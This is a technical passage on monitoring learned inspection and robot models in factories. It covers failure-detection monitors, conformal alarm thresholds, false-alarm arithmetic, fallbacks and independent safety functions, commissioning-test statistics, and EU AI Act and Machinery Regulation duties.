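The same error score can't work well for both inspecting parts and checking that the lighting is within the operating envelope. Inspection needs a score that rises for a crack but not for a dimmer lamp, and the lighting check needs the opposite. A grey card suits the lighting check because its brightness in the image changes with the lamp but not with cracks in the part.

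### Disagreement between models

Models trained on the same data from different random starting points tend to agree where the data constrains them and differ elsewhere. The cooling controller with ten networks used disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. A robot monitor can instead sample several movements from one model in the same situation and measure how much they differ. Both methods fail when the training data leads to the same mistake in every network or sampled movement.

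*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of monitor on a real robot controlled by fine-tuned versions of π0.5. The percentages are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed attempts that raised an alarm and the share of successful attempts that did not. Guessing would score 50%.

| Monitor | What it measures | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes | Time per check |
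|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Disagreement between proposed movements | 61% | 72% | 55% | 224 ms |
| RND | Unfamiliar observations | 66% | 72% | 70% | 83 ms |
| FIPER | Both of these | 51% | 76% | 80% | 225 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | The robot model's internal signals | 69% | 89% | 68% | 67 ms |
| ReAP | Present images and the predicted result of the next movement | 71% | 90% | 80% | 81 ms |

ReAP learns from recordings of successful and failed attempts. One part rates the risk in the current images. The other predicts how a compressed version of the images will change if the robot makes its proposed movement, and rates the risk in that prediction before the arm moves. The times include the 67 milliseconds that π0.5 needs. The part that looks only at current images takes 10 milliseconds.

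ReAP's average of 80% is the best in the comparison, but a factory would find it hard to accept. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of failures and wrongly interrupts 20% of successes, and the robot would succeed in 950 of 1,000 attempts. The monitor would catch 40 of the 50 failures and interrupt 190 attempts that would have succeeded.

Early alarms tend to be less accurate. In one simulated test, Diff-DAgger, a monitor that estimates how uncertain the robot model is about its movements, raised its first alarm an average of 16% of the way through a failed attempt, but its balanced accuracy was only 53%. In another simulated test, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 81%, but its average alarm time was 81% of the way through, when the robot may already have dropped the part. That average counts missed failures as 100%.

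Liu, Qing and colleagues recorded the alarms without letting them affect the robot, so nobody knows how many failures stopping it would have prevented. They also trained and calibrated the monitor on the same three tasks they tested it on, which makes the test easier than moving to a new site.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Each of these checks produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. Conformal methods compare a new case's score with those of calibration cases, which are normal cases the model didn't train on. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) applies this to factory sensors. The conformal p-value is the share of calibration cases that scored at least as high as the new one. If only 3 of 1,000 did, the p-value is 0.3%, and a chart with a 1% limit raises an alarm.

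The method requires the calibration cases and new normal cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but the readings don't have to follow a normal distribution. Burger likens exchangeability to a stable process.

If a plant sets its threshold at the highest of 99 normal scores, a new normal score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. But this is an average over all the calibration sets the plant could have collected. For any one set, there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the true false-alarm rate is above 1%.

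*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) calculates how many samples a plant needs to support the stronger claim that the rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. It needs 299, the smallest m for which 0.99ᵐ is no more than 0.05. With 150 samples, the lowest limit it can claim at that confidence is 1.98%.

Deng aimed for a false-alarm rate of at most 10% and measured average rates between 4.8% and 6.8% on screen-printing images. On images of magnetic tiles, one split of the data reached 12.3%, which can happen occasionally because the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. Controlling the false-alarm rate doesn't prevent missed defects. One detector had an AUROC of 97.4% on the screen prints but caught only 71% of the small defects, with a range of 46% to 88% across splits.

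The guarantee doesn't cover distribution shift. This matters less for a check that only needs to detect changed conditions, because the guarantee limits false alarms while conditions are normal, and operators want extra alarms after a change. Using a monitor to distinguish success from failure under the new conditions is harder.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE, a monitor that reads a robot model's internal signals, after changes in objects, clutter, lighting or instructions. They then added attempts under varied conditions to the monitor's training and calibration data. The figures are F1 scores for finding failures, averaged over strict and loose thresholds.

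| Robot model and setting | Alarm on every attempt | SAFE, original conditions only | With varied conditions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 53% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 83% | 86% | 87% |
| π0, real robot | 73% | 41% | 54% |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 77% | 75% | 81% |

Raising an alarm on every attempt is useless in practice, but it gets a high F1 score when most attempts fail. On the real robot with π0, SAFE scored far below this baseline, and the added data only partly closed the gap. The shift may not be the only cause of the low score, because the robot's original calibration data contained just 14 successful attempts. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shifts.

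*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) weights the calibration scores so that the alarm threshold can follow a changing signal. This suits a signal that changes with the seasons, but if the threshold also follows the signal from a slowly failing bearing, the alarm could fail to sound before the bearing breaks.

### Two hundred false alarms a day

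Suppose a line runs 20,000 cycles a day and ten of them leave the envelope. A check that catches all ten but has a 1% false-alarm rate will also raise about 200 false alarms, so only one alarm in 21 is real. If each takes two minutes to investigate, the false alarms take almost seven hours a day. Staff will probably stop looking carefully long before they have seen all ten real departures.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.05% for half the alarms to be real. Deng's method requires about 6,000 independent normal samples to claim that rate with 95% confidence. The line produces that many samples in a few hours, but consecutive pictures of one batch under one lamp are not independent.

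Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely during an attempt. If a robot monitor checks 20 times per attempt, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it interrupts 18% of good attempts. SAFE avoids this build-up by calibrating its threshold on whole attempts.

Lasting departures are easier to separate from noise. If someone knocks the camera, every later picture changes. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut false alarms from 200 a day to about two if errors were independent, but they often aren't, as with the lift forks in the warehouse. The rule would also miss a departure that lasts only one cycle.

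Alternatively, the plant can count alarms. A thousand normal cycles should produce about ten alarms. If errors are independent, a line of this size would produce more than 20 per thousand cycles only about once a month. A jump to 30 is therefore a good reason to inspect the camera, even if nobody has investigated the individual alarms.

### What the checks miss

None of the image checks can detect concept shift, such as a switch from customer A's order to customer B's, because the images stay the same. The order number in the sample envelope shows this change if someone has recorded whose standard the model learned. Random re-inspection also helps. If B objects to 3% of the housings, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

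Some faults occur after the model's decision. Suppose an air valve sticks and fails to push a rejected housing off the conveyor. The picture is normal and the model's answer is right, but the customer receives a scratched part. A counter on the reject bin would catch this fault because it would count fewer parts than the model rejected. Neuromeka's force sensor similarly checks the result of a step that the camera can't judge.

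Staff may also put too much trust in the spot a detector highlights. In Deng's screen-printing tests, the highlighted spot was on the real defect in 230 of 378 alarms. But in eight of the nine combinations of detector and imaging method, the highlighted spots matched the locations of defects in other pictures about as often. Defects tended to occur in the same areas, so a detector could highlight the right area without having responded to the defect.

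### A new steel product and a failing bearing

A model can mistake a harmless change for a fault. *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection* (2026) warns that a model that finds defects well on circuit boards may raise excessive false alarms on clean boards when their appearance changes.

In *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2024) studied the problem using simulated data from a steel mill that presses strip thinner between rolls. The simulator was based on measurements from a real plant. The first 8,000 of the 10,000 samples show one common product. The rest fall into four blocks of 500: a second product, the same product during a bearing failure, a third product, and a fourth.

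The team trained four standard anomaly detectors, including an isolation forest and an autoencoder, on data from the common product. All the detectors tended to flag the new products as well as the bearing failure. A separate change detector found all four changes within 50 samples but couldn't identify which one was the failure.

Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues then retrained a classifier on labelled batches of 50 samples and plotted how much each sensor contributed to its predictions. During the failure, the contributions of motor current and torque at the affected rolls dropped clearly, which could prompt a person to investigate. When the team tried to automate that judgement, the automated check also flagged torque at two other sets of rolls, probably by mistake. The method needs labels, and one simulated failure is weak evidence that it would work on others.

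A simpler method is to compare alarms with the plant's existing production schedule. Three of the four changes coincide with a new product, so the comparison would immediately single out the fourth, the bearing failure. A bearing that failed during a product change would still be hard to spot.

Leest and colleagues describe a more general version of this reasoning. If a measurement changes along with its known causes, and the relationship between them holds, the causes explain the change. If it changes while its causes stay the same, something else is wrong. In the mill, torque should rise when the strip is harder, but not when the same product is running at the same settings. They have only outlined this proposal and have not yet tested it in a plant.

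*FactoryBench* similarly defines a robot fault as a departure from the response expected for a given command and set of conditions. It also tested whether six language models could interpret robot sensor data. None scored above 50% on the structured questions after correction for guessing, but newer models have since replaced the strongest of them.

Once staff have confirmed that a change is harmless, they can extend the envelope instead of silencing the alarm. For some inspection detectors, the correction by Han and colleagues needs only a few verified good parts from the new batch. The recalibrated detector must then pass its tests again under the new conditions.

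### What happens after an alarm

Under the University of York's guidance, a vehicle should detect when its defined conditions no longer hold and then move to a safe state by handing control to a driver or reaching a condition of minimum risk. In a factory, the fallback may be to send a part to an inspector, slow a robot down or return a valve to conventional control.

The fallback has to be quick, because a gripper moving at 0.5 metres a second travels about 4 cm during ReAP's 81 milliseconds and 11 cm during STAC's 224 milliseconds, before the arm begins to brake.

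The fallback for rejected inputs also needs enough capacity. On the bottle line, the distribution filter rejected 59% of the images in the bad period. At that rate, if the line made 60 bottles a minute and one inspector could examine ten a minute, the line would have to slow to about 17 bottles a minute or let unchecked bottles through.

People who act as the fallback also need practice. Staff who once adjusted the valves at Yokkaichi by hand may be out of practice after more than four years of model control, and an alarm is likely to come when conditions are already unusual.

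### Safety functions that do not depend on the model

People can't rely on a monitor that misses a fifth of failures to protect them. They need safety functions that the model can't override. For example, a light curtain cuts power to a robot when someone breaks its beam, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the controller commands. At Yokkaichi, the plant's interlocks, which block dangerous valve settings, stayed active while the model controlled the column.

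Independence matters because the failure rates of the model and the interlock multiply only if they fail independently. Suppose a model gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and an independent interlock fails to block one in 1,000 such commands. A dangerous command then gets through about once in a million hours. Now suppose the interlock uses the model's camera, and a dirty lens causes 5% of the dangerous commands and also disables the interlock. Dangerous commands then get through about once every 20,000 hours, roughly 50 times as often.

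An independent sensor still has to cover where people are. The driverless forklift's sensor probably did not cover the worker under its forks, and the forklift resumed work by itself. A safer design would require someone to check the area and then restart the machine.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a good fallback only if the stopped machine is safe. A gripper that opens when it loses power drops whatever it is holding, and a press that halts halfway can keep a person trapped. At a data centre, stopping the cooling controller must not stop the pumps, because the servers keep producing heat.

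Chemical reactors show how little time there may be. Suppose a tank holds 5,000 kg of liquid that takes 2 kilojoules per kilogram to warm by 1°C, and the reaction releases 200 kilowatts. If the cooling stops, the temperature rises by

200 / (5,000 × 2) = 0.02°C a second

or 12°C in ten minutes. Many reactions run about twice as fast when they are 10°C warmer, so the heating speeds up too. Closing the feed valve helps, but the material already in the tank continues to react. The safe state for this reactor is therefore full cooling with no feed. Its cooling-water valve should open when it loses power, and its feed valve should close.

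The right fallback can also change within a single cycle. A robot with an empty gripper can usually stop where it is, but a soldering robot has to lift its iron off the joint first, because leaving it there would overheat the circuit board.

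## Commissioning tests

A commissioning test checks on site whether a system's model, envelope checks and fallbacks work well enough for production. How much it can show depends on the number of trials and the conditions they cover.

### What an ordinary acceptance test leaves open

The IEC standard defines factory and site acceptance tests as demonstrations that a system conforms to its specification. Its checklists include wiring, alarms, restarts, and input and output connections. An engineer can check 400 connections one at a time. If an alarm sounds when a tank reaches its limit, the same program will sound it again next time unless something breaks.

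Nobody has written down the right answer for every picture a learned model might receive, and a model that classifies one scratched housing correctly may still misclassify the next. A commissioning test therefore has to estimate, from a sample, how often the model fails across the site's conditions. It also has to confirm that the envelope checks respond when conditions leave the envelope, and that the fallback then works.

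The IEC standard excludes advanced process control, which includes software that uses a model of a process to control it. A controller like the one at Yokkaichi probably falls into that category, so the buyer and supplier would have to agree on their own tests.

Machine vision has more specific guidance. Buyers of measuring instruments can rely on an established figure, measurement uncertainty, but systems that sort parts into classes had no equivalent, according to Part 3 of the German guideline VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 (VDI, 2017). Part 3 introduces some equivalents, though VDI considers a single scheme for all such systems hardly possible. Part 3.1 (VDI, 2020) covers several methods, including a decision based on an agreed set of sample parts, a statistical test with a sampling plan, and an analysis of how clearly the system separates good parts from bad ones. A later draft (DIN Media, 2023)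 covers surface inspection of flat steel, where the methods in Part 3.1 are impracticable, probably because separate sample parts cannot be fed through a line that makes one continuous strip.

### Five stages from test rig to production

A learned system can go through five stages. At each stage, conditions are more realistic and mistakes have more serious consequences. The table shows one sensible way to divide the decisions.

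| Stage | Main measurements | Who decides whether to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Test rig | How performance changes with light, camera position and so on | Developer |
| Factory acceptance | Results on parts the buyer has brought; alarms and fallbacks | Buyer |
| Site acceptance | The same parts again; final lights, cameras and timing; safety functions | Buyer, with a process expert and a safety engineer |
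| Running in parallel | Disagreements with the existing process over weeks or months | Quality manager |
| Limited production | Failures, interventions, output and the work left for people | Plant manager |

On a test rig, developers can dim the lamps until the model fails without spoiling customers' orders. At this stage, they use a pass mark, like the 70% at Siemens, only to decide whether to test the model under more difficult conditions.

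For the factory test, the buyer should bring parts that the supplier has never seen, then keep them for the site test. If the system catches 58 of 59 defective parts at the supplier's premises and 41 of the same 59 at the plant, the difference must come from the installation or the surroundings rather than the parts.

Medical-device makers divide the work at the plant further. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) describes an installation check of cameras, firmware and calibration, then an operational check that inputs produce valid outputs, and finally a performance check under normal production conditions.

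After the first stage, the developer should not decide alone whether the system passes. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, draft guidance on AI in medicine manufacturing, makes an expert on the production process responsible for the pass marks. Ando says in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* that some requirements, such as safety, security and staying within the site's limits, should be gates, which a system must pass whatever its average score. A robot that packs 99% of boxes correctly but fails to stop for a person would therefore fail the test.

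### Running beside the existing process

In parallel running, the model receives live data, but its answers do not affect production. Zanon Diaz and colleagues recommend two to three months of this for models that inspect high-risk medical devices, while people continue to inspect by hand. The model's answers stay hidden from the inspectors, who might otherwise copy them, and agreement between the two would then mean little.

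Afterwards, someone re-examines the parts on which they disagreed. Suppose the model and the inspectors both caught 80 defective parts, the model alone caught 15, and the inspectors alone caught 4. The model thus caught 80 of the inspectors' 84, or 95%, and the inspectors caught 80 of the model's 95, or 84%. Neither figure includes defects that both missed. If their misses are independent, the expected number of those is

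15 × 4 / 80 = 0.75

The true number is probably higher, because faint scratches are hard for both people and models to detect. Staff can also re-inspect a random sample of the parts that both passed, but the sample has to be large if defects are rare.

An operator learns less about a control model from parallel running, because the plant's records show only what happened under the settings that staff chose, not what would have happened under the model's. The six months at Yokkaichi when staff entered acceptable recommendations by hand were a compromise, because the engineers saw the real effects of the model's settings and a person could still reject a bad one.

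Robots are even harder to test, because a model that only observes someone else's work never encounters the situations its own mistakes would cause. After site acceptance, a robot therefore usually has to do supervised work on real parts, perhaps in a spare cell where a dropped part doesn't stop the line.

### Limited production

In limited production, the system does the real job on one line, product or shift, and the old quality checks stay in place. The five-hour run at Neuromeka was close to this. Staff tested soldered cables with a 2.5 kg load for a minute and measured the electrical resistance between each pair of cables, as in routine production. Kim and colleagues report that an operator's ordinary quality inspection found both failed insertions before the two faulty motors could continue down the line.

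Continuous work can expose problems that separate trials miss. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), from Holiday Robotics, includes seven simulated industrial tasks in which nobody resets the scene between jobs, so a part that the robot drops in one job can block the next. The benchmark counts completed, failed and unfinished jobs, and measures output, time per job and motor energy. Its developers have not yet used it to compare robot models in continuous runs.

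The plant should decide in advance when to return to the old process. Suppose it accepts a 1% failure rate and the robot does 100 cycles a day. At that rate, five or more failures in one day would happen by chance about once in 290 days. If the true rate were 5%, it would happen on more than half of all days. Five failures in a day is therefore a reasonable signal to stop.

### How many trials without a failure

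If a system fails with probability p and its trials are independent, it completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The times in the table use Neuromeka's average of 159 seconds per motor, excluding safety pauses, and count one motor as one trial.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time |
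|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 2.6 hours |
| 1% or more | 299 | 13 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 132 hours |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 | 55 days |

Reducing the claimed failure rate tenfold requires about ten times as many trials. Zanon Diaz and colleagues give 95% confidence and 99% reliability as typical values for high-risk inspections, which requires 299 trials.

Robot studies often use too few trials to estimate a success rate precisely. *RoboLab* (2026) ran each model ten times per task and warns that the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. With 100 trials, it is about 10 points. Even after 20 successes in 20 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, or 17% with the stricter two-sided bound in *Physical AI* (2026).

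A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A robot that fails once in 1,000 cycles has a tenth of the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. The plant can allow a failure or two if it runs more trials. Every test in the next table gives the same protection against accepting a robot with a failure rate of 1%.

| Failures allowed | Trials | Time | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
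|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 13 hours | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 21 hours | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 28 hours | 97% | 39% |

Before the test, the plant has to choose how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. If it starts with 299 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, a bad robot gets two chances to pass.

### Two failures in 324 operations

Neuromeka's robot failed in 2 of 324 insertion-and-soldering operations, or 0.6%. If the operations were independent, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 0.07% to 2.2%, or from about one failure in 1,300 operations to one in 45. Counted by motor, the robot failed on 2 of 108, and the interval is 0.2% to 6.5%.

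The operations were not independent. Each motor was used in three of them, so a badly seated motor could spoil all three. All 324 took place in one run at one station, with the same calibration and probably with cables from only a few batches. Both failures also happened in the same way, with black cables.

Statisticians allow for such grouping by calculating an effective number of trials. If n trials fall into groups of m, and outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, then

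effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 324 cables came from six batches of 54, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same batch. The run would then provide only as much information as about 51 independent trials.

A one-day test also misses conditions that occur only on other days. If a problem arises on one day in five, for example when a particular supplier's cables arrive, a one-day test has an 80% chance of missing it. Testing on 14 separate days cuts that to about 4%. If a plant has 13 hours for testing, 20 cycles a day over three weeks will therefore usually reveal more than one long session. The plant still needs at least one long run, because motors heat up and solder builds up on the iron.

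*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that for a claim about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects tested matters, not the number of attempts. For example, a system that has made three hundred attempts with the same five bags has been tested on only five objects.

### Planting defective parts

At a plant with a 0.2% defect rate, a random sample of 299 parts has a 55% chance of containing no defective parts. A program that passed every part could then get a perfect score, as it would have on Amazon's warehouse images. To show that an inspection model misses fewer than 5% of defects, a plant needs 59 defective parts, and the model has to catch all of them. Finding 59 in normal production would mean inspecting about 29,500 parts by hand, because the parts the model rejects don't include the defects it missed. Staff therefore have to mix defective parts in with the good ones.

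Each important type of defect needs its own 59 defective test parts. If a test set contains 50 scratched parts and 9 cracked ones and the model catches all of them, it could still miss up to 28% of cracks, at 95% confidence.

Zanon Diaz and colleagues cite a recommendation that 25% to 50% of the parts used to validate an inspection method be defective. The recommendation includes both borderline and obvious defects, with artificial ones where real ones are unavailable. The PIC/S draft discourages generated test data, such as data made with generative AI. The two are compatible if staff damage real parts instead of editing pictures, because a scratch made with a needle is still photographed with the site's lamps and camera. However, it may be deeper or straighter than a real scratch, so even a few real ones are worth including for comparison.

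Overall accuracy on a test set with far more defects than normal production doesn't predict accuracy on the line, so the plant should report missed defects and false rejects separately. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) gives false rejects per 1,000 good parts, which a production manager can easily convert into a cost.

Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, describe a test of this kind for plastic strips of five liquid-filled vials. The customer supplied 141 defective strips and 120 good ones. The machine photographed each strip ten times, and the result for a strip counted as correct if at least seven of the ten answers were right. To be accepted, the machine had to do at least as well as human inspectors on the same strips. The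 team set the thresholds on separate data.

The machine detected about 97% of the defective strips and passed about 96% of the good ones. Ferrari and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the machine missed five of the 141 defective strips, the true miss rate could be as high as 7%. Photographing each strip ten times adds little precision to this estimate because the photographs show the same defect.

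The seven-out-of-ten rule also hides some misses. Suppose the machine detects a faint mark 70% of the time. A strip with that mark has about a 65% chance of counting as correctly classified, but if the production line inspects each strip once, three in ten such strips pass undetected. Reporting the share of single inspections that were correct would avoid this.

A plant can test the model on current production, comparing its outputs with a trusted reference such as a careful second inspection, or on a catalogue of sample parts. VDI's guideline covers both methods. Current production is more realistic, but a catalogue contains enough defects for the test and lets the plant repeat it later.

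### Choosing the test conditions

Tests in the middle of the envelope are weak evidence about its edges. In the imaginary housing cell, the dangerous combination was dim light with a fast conveyor, although the model handled either alone. Seven conditions with two extremes each have 128 combinations, and testing each combination with 59 defective parts would take 7,552 inspections. Six well-chosen set-ups can include every pair of extremes at least once. They would reveal the problem with dim light and a fast conveyor, but could miss a failure that requires three extremes together.

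The failure rate at the edges differs from the overall rate in production. Suppose the cell spends 95% of its time in ordinary conditions, where it misses 0.2% of defects, and 5% at the edges, where it misses 4%. Overall, it misses 0.39% of defects, and slightly more than half of those misses occur at the edges. A plant needs one score from normal production to forecast the number of misses, and another from the edges to decide whether the envelope is too wide.

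Staff can move the cameras and change the lights on purpose to test whether the model keeps working within the envelope, and whether the envelope check detects conditions outside it and the fallback takes over. If the limit for camera movement is 0.5 mm, they can shift the camera by 0.4 mm and run the planted defects, then shift it by 1 mm and confirm that the line stops. They should also look for the point where the model begins to fail. A model that works at 500 lux but fails at 490 has almost no margin if the lower limit is 500.

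Changing one condition at a time helps. In simulated tests by Huang and colleagues, a robot model trained with one fixed camera succeeded in 91.1% of attempts with the camera in its usual position and 16.8% with the camera in altered positions.

| What changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Camera orientation | 45.7% |
| Camera position around the scene | 13.2% |
| Camera distance and image scale | 1.1% |

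The ranges of movement aren't equivalent, and an ordinary robot might do better because the team had hidden this one's wrist camera. But an integrator who saw this pattern on a test rig would know to fix the camera's distance especially firmly, and could not have learned that from the combined score of 16.8%.

### Keeping the test separate from tuning

A test set loses its value if developers use it to improve the model. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of an inspection model, each with a true miss rate of 5%. Each has about a 5% chance of catching all 59 planted defects. If the versions' misses are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version gets a perfect score. The developer might then choose that version in good faith and report a miss rate below 5%.

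The draft Annex 22 proposes safeguards for test data. The plant either collects the data after training or sets it aside before training begins, and records how many times the data has been used. Parts used in the final test should generally not have appeared in training. Staff who have seen the test data should not train the model unless they work with a colleague who hasn't seen it.

The pass marks also need to be in writing before the test. PIC/S's draft requires them to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, so the plant has to measure its present inspectors first. Nobody may have checked how many defects they miss. If the inspectors catch only 70% of dangerous cracks, matching them may not be good enough.

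Robot tests leave more room for judgement, such as whether a bag that sticks out slightly counts as packed. Under a protocol in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, researchers write the success criteria first and have someone else score the runs. They match the starting positions using overlaid images, alternate between models without telling the scorer which is running, and report counts instead of percentages. A plant could adopt all of this at little cost.

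### Changes that call for a retest

A test result applies to the system that was tested. *Physical AI* notes that changing a robot model's control rate, or how much of the recent past it receives, makes it a different system for evaluation purposes. Under the draft Annex 22, staff would assess any change to the model, the surrounding system, the process or the physical items the model examines, and would have to justify a decision not to retest.

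Requiring a full test after every change would discourage maintenance. Plant staff can often run a smaller test if they know what the change could have affected.

| Change | What it can affect | A smaller retest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Any answer, including ones that used to be right | Stored images through both versions, then all the planted defects |
| New product or customer | The look of the parts and the right answers | New good and defective parts for that order only |
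| Moved or replaced camera | Every picture | Position marks and grey card, then planted defects |
| Maintenance | The replaced component and anything it touches | A measured movement, known parts and a short run |
| Software update | Image processing, timing or both | Old and new outputs for the same inputs, plus the measured control rate |

Stored images make it much less work to check a retrained inspection model. Staff can run 10,000 old images through both the old and new versions and look only at those where the answers differ. If the answers differ on 40 images and the new version is right on 30, it has improved overall but made 10 new mistakes. If all 10 involve the same kind of crack, the plant may prefer the old version. This comparison misses mistakes that both versions make, so the planted defects are still necessary. In medical-device manufacturing, Zanon Diaz and colleagues expect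 full revalidation after retraining.

Stored images cannot be used to test a system after its camera has moved, since they were taken from the old position. They are also a poor test of a retrained robot, because its new movements would have led to different images. The robot has to attempt the task again, and comparing two versions takes many attempts. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per version.

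Two methods can reduce the number of trials needed. A sequential test checks the results as they arrive and stops once the difference is clear, with stopping limits that account for the repeated checking. Graded scores give credit for partial progress, such as picking up a bag but failing to insert it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines the two, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with graded scores. Graded scores are suitable for checking whether performance has deteriorated, but they can't replace the final pass rate, because the customer needs the bag fully inserted in the box.

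A short retest reliably finds only large problems. After a gripper change, 59 cycles without a failure take 2.6 hours and rule out a failure rate of 5% or more. A robot whose failure rate has risen from 0.5% to 2% still has a 30% chance of passing this test. Staff should therefore inspect its work more closely than usual for some days after it returns to production.

Moving the system to another building calls for the full site test. Ando treats transfer to a new site as a separate phase from a single-site pilot, with its own evidence.

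### Very low failure rates

No practical test can show that a failure is extremely rare. To show, at 95% confidence, that a robot makes a dangerous movement less than once in a million hours, a plant would need about three million hours of operation without one. That would take 342 years with one robot running continuously, or more than three years with 100. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the test, and only if nobody had retrained the model in the meantime.

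Simulation only slightly reduces the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) investigates how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still get a valid confidence interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method of this kind that reduces the number of real trials by up to a quarter when simulated and real results agree closely, but not at all when they are unrelated. Even the largest reduction would leave more than 2,200 of the 2,995 trials needed to rule out a 0.1% failure rate.

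A separate check on the model's work can help much more. Suppose 299 failure-free cycles show that a soldering robot leaves a cable loose less than 1% of the time. Staff then test 59 deliberately loose cables with an electrical tester, which detects them all, so it misses fewer than 5%. Together, the two results put the rate of undetected loose cables below 0.05%, or one in 2,000, after 358 trials. Showing this directly would take 5,990 trials. Confidence in the combined result is at least 90%, not 95%, because either bound could be wrong.

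Testing with planted failures works only if they resemble the robot's real ones. Neuromeka's two loose cables were fully inserted for a moment, and a tester that checked them then would have passed them. Adding real failures to the planted set as they occur makes the next test more realistic.

The objection is strongest where a failure could injure someone. No feasible number of successful packing cycles could justify removing a light curtain, so the safety case must rely on protective functions that don't depend on the model. For a missed scratch or a badly packed bag, a failure-rate limit of 1% or 0.1% may be enough, and testing for that takes days.

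Production cycles can add to the evidence from commissioning tests. At 180 cycles a day, a robot completes about 45,000 in 250 working days, and if a reliable downstream check finds no failures among them, the upper bound on the failure rate falls below 0.01%. But the count starts again each time the model is retrained. A supplier that updates its model every month would never have more than about 3,800 cycles on one version, enough for a bound of about 0.08%. An operator that needs evidence of a very low failure rate therefore has a reason to refuse updates that bring only small improvements.

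## Legal duties and official guidance

A buyer can use a contract to require that a model be tested and retested at its site. Without such a contract, the law only sometimes requires someone to show that the model suits the site, mostly when a failure could hurt people.

### Site data in the EU AI Act

Article 10(4) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) comes closest to legally requiring site-specific training. Providers of "high-risk" systems must use training, validation and testing data that take into account the particular features of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the system is meant to work. A provider is a firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

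The duty goes only as far as the system's intended purpose requires, and the provider defines that purpose. The provider therefore doesn't necessarily need data from the buyer's plant. A firm that sells a system for "indoor packing lines lit at 500 to 1,000 lux" could collect data on several such lines without visiting the customer's line.

Under Article 42(1), if a provider has trained and tested a system on data that reflects its intended setting, authorities presume that the system complies with Article 10(4). The presumption doesn't cover accuracy, which is a separate requirement. If the Act applied to the Siemens team's robot, the team's factory data would be a good start towards the presumption, but the robot still failed too often.

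Most factory models are not high-risk under the Act. A model is high-risk if its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, that must undergo an independent assessment. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified that systems used solely for quality control, automation or performance optimisation are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

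A model that looks for scratches on plastic housings is therefore outside the high-risk rules. A model that checks the seals of gas valves also does quality control, but its provider would find it much harder to claim the exemption. For a packing robot, whether the exemption applies may depend on the other equipment in the cell. If a light curtain stops the arm regardless of the model's output, the integrator can argue that a failure of the model endangers nobody.

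### New dates and a separate route for machinery

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that providers need were late and many countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities.

| Rules | Original start | Present start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as safety components in gas supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as lifts and pressure equipment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
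| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

The last row shows the biggest change for factories. Caroli (2026) reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the European Parliament wanted to take all regulated products out of the AI Act, arguing that they already had enough rules, and that the negotiations nearly failed over this dispute. The final text moved only machinery, so Articles 10 and 42 no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering data, accuracy, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

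The Commission must reflect Article 10, among other provisions, so a duty to consider the setting of use should return for machines by August 2028. It doesn't have to reflect Article 42, so machine builders can't count on that article's presumption.

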